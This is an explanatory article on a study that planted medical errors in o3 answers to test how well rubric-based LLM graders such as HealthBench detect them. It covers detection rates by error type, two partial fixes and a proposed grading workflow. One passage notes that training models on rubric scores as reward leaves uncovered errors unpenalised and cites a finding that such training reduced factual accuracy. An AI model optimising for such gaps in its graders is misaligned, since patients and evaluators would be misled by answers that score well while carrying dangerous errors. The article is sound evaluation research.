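Farrow and colleagues did this on a large scale, starting with OpenAI's o3 answers to 500 HealthBench questions. Two models identified which of 13 error types could fit each answer, and another model inserted one error without changing the rest. Software checked the size of the edit, and a further model checked that the error was present and could affect care. GPT-4.1 then graded the resulting 1,921 pairs of original and altered answers with the HealthBench rubrics.

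Twelve reviewers, including five doctors and four medical students, checked 117 pairs from this and two similar sets, with two reviewers for each pair. In 80% of reviews, they said the error could change the patient's diagnosis or management. In one pair, the altered answer recommended aspirin for a child with an ear infection, and both reviewers recognised the danger. Reviewers were unanimous about dosage errors but split on fabricated evidence, since an invented study can support advice that is correct anyway.

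The review confirms that most of the errors matter. But because the researchers had highlighted the altered words, it doesn't show that a physician reading the whole answer would have noticed the errors.

The researchers then compared the two scores in each pair, using a paired version of the AUROC:

paired AUROC = share of pairs in which the original scores higher + ½ × share of ties

For HealthBench, this is 0.311 + ½ × 0.577, or about 0.599. The experiment also covered HealthBench Professional and LiveMedBench, which uses cases from online medical consultations.

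| Test | Original scored higher | Tied | Altered answer scored higher | Paired AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% | 0.599 |
| LiveMedBench | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% | 0.544 |
| HealthBench Professional | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% | 0.516 |

The original answer scored higher than the altered one in 31.1% of pairs and lower in 11.2%, and the rest tied. The AUROC of 0.599 therefore does not mean that the worse answer scored higher 40% of the time. When the altered answer did score higher, the most likely reason is that the grader judged an unrelated criterion inconsistently. Such inconsistencies should favour the original about as often, so the rubrics probably detected only about 20% of the errors (31.1% minus 11.2%).

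Some types of error were much easier to detect than others. The examples here are invented.

| Error type | Example | Original scored higher | Answers with no relevant criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under-triage | Telling the woman to wait a month | 72.8% | 24% |
| Treatment error | Treating endocarditis with steroids alone | 60.5% | 45% |
| Missed contraindication | Giving penicillin despite a severe allergy | 56.7% | 47% |
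| Over-triage | Calling an ambulance for a cold | 46.6% | 47% |
| Omission | Leaving out the blood cultures | 33.6% | 35% |
| Wrong diagnosis | Diagnosing pulmonary embolism | 31.3% | 41% |
| Overgeneralisation | Applying a trial in young men to everyone | 20.3% | 64% |
| Dosage error | Giving ten times the gentamicin | 19.9% | 72% |
| Additional diagnosis | Adding lupus without evidence | 19.0% | 80% |
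| Evidence fabrication | Citing a study that doesn't exist | 18.8% | 95% |
| Overconfidence | Calling endocarditis certain before any tests | 17.8% | 79% |
| Threshold error | Investigating fever only above 40°C | 15.8% | 88% |
| Failure to seek information | Not asking about earlier antibiotics | Only 6 pairs | 33% |

A physician writing a rubric can easily foresee that a patient needs urgent care, but it is almost impossible to foresee every dose and cut-off that a model might mention. Overall, 66% of the altered answers had no question-specific criterion relevant to the error.

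Even relevant criteria separated the answers poorly (AUROC 0.609), so missing criteria are only part of the explanation. The researchers counted a criterion as relevant to a dosage error if it referred to the drug. "Recommends gentamicin" would therefore count, even though an answer giving ten times the correct dose would still meet it.

Longer rubrics didn't solve the problem either. Questions with more criteria had fewer ties, but the extra criteria often broke a tie in favour of the wrong answer. A newer grader, Gemini 3.1 Pro, raised the AUROC from 0.608 to 0.656 on a similar set of pairs.

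These blind spots also affect model training, because some developers now use rubric scores as a reward. Such training does nothing to discourage errors that no criterion covers. Farrow and colleagues cite a study by Mahmoud and colleagues in which training on rubric scores made answers more complete but less factually accurate.

### Two partial repairs

Farrow and colleagues first tried adding a criterion for each of the 13 error types. The new criteria caught 90.6% of the fabricated evidence and 86.4% of the over-triage, but only 30.8% of the dosage errors and 2.2% of the omissions.

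The grader is much worse at detecting fabricated evidence than its result suggests. When the researchers replaced the invented studies in 30 answers with real ones published after 2024, the grader called 29 of them fabricated, along with 8 of 10 real studies from before 2024. It apparently treated almost any added study as invented. Looking up each study in PubMed would have been far more reliable.

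The other fix gave the grader access to Google. The grader split each answer into claims, searched for evidence on each and marked the claims that the results did not support. The researchers tested it on 380 pairs that the rubrics had scored as ties. It extracted the planted error as a claim in 88.7% of pairs and marked it as unsupported in 87.5% of those, so it caught about 78% of the errors that the rubrics had missed.

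It also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers. Nobody checked whether those claims were wrong, and some may have been, since o3 makes mistakes of its own. Until somebody does, a flag is reason for a physician to check the claim, but not enough to lower a score.

### Specific criteria or broad judgement

Another of the team's experiments tested graders on 490 pairs of correct and false answers to medical questions. With 12 general criteria, the AUROC was 0.583 for the weakest grader and 0.794 for the strongest. With about 29 detailed criteria per question, the figures were 0.785 and 0.826. The choice of grader mattered much less with detailed criteria because they supplied facts that the weak grader didn't know.

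The model that wrote the detailed rubrics had seen the research behind the correct answer, an advantage few rubrics would have in practice. A third set of rubrics, written for each question but in general terms, did worse than the 12 general criteria with the strongest grader (0.669). The general list at least included a direct check of whether the facts were right, and adapting a rubric to the question helps little unless it gives the grader facts to check.

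Specific criteria suit the parts of a case discussion that physicians can predict. In the endocarditis case, they can expect a good discussant to mention the murmur and ask for blood cultures, and different graders will mostly agree on whether that happened. Broad judgement is less repeatable, but it lets a physician object to an unforeseen dangerous dose or credit an original argument. Farrow and colleagues did not test how often physicians do this. If unaided physicians also missed most of the planted errors, the argument for broad judgement would be much weaker.

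### Dividing the work

A sensible way to grade case discussions would be to give each kind of checker the work it does best. Before anyone reads the discussions, two physicians would write the criteria, including negative ones for errors they can foresee. At least one of them should not know the final diagnosis, or the rubric may reward only arguments that turned out to be right.

Software would look up every reference, and a citation checker would compare each claim with the passage cited for it. Two automated graders from different companies would mark each criterion and quote the words that satisfied it. A physician would settle their disagreements and also check a random sample of the criteria on which they agreed, because otherwise no human would see an error that both graders made.

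Another physician would read the whole discussion alongside the case presentation, before seeing any other results. This reader would judge how well the discussant weighed the evidence, and look for dangerous errors and good arguments that the rubric had left out. For a case outside the reader's field, a specialist should do the same. If the reader found the tenfold dose of gentamicin, the researchers could add a criterion for it and regrade every discussion of that case.

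The results should stay separate, because an average would hide a dangerous mistake behind good marks elsewhere. The altered answer would get 65% on the rubric and a note that its gentamicin dose could cause serious harm. The researchers could also plant errors in a few discussions without telling the checkers. The share the checkers caught would roughly indicate how many real errors were getting through.
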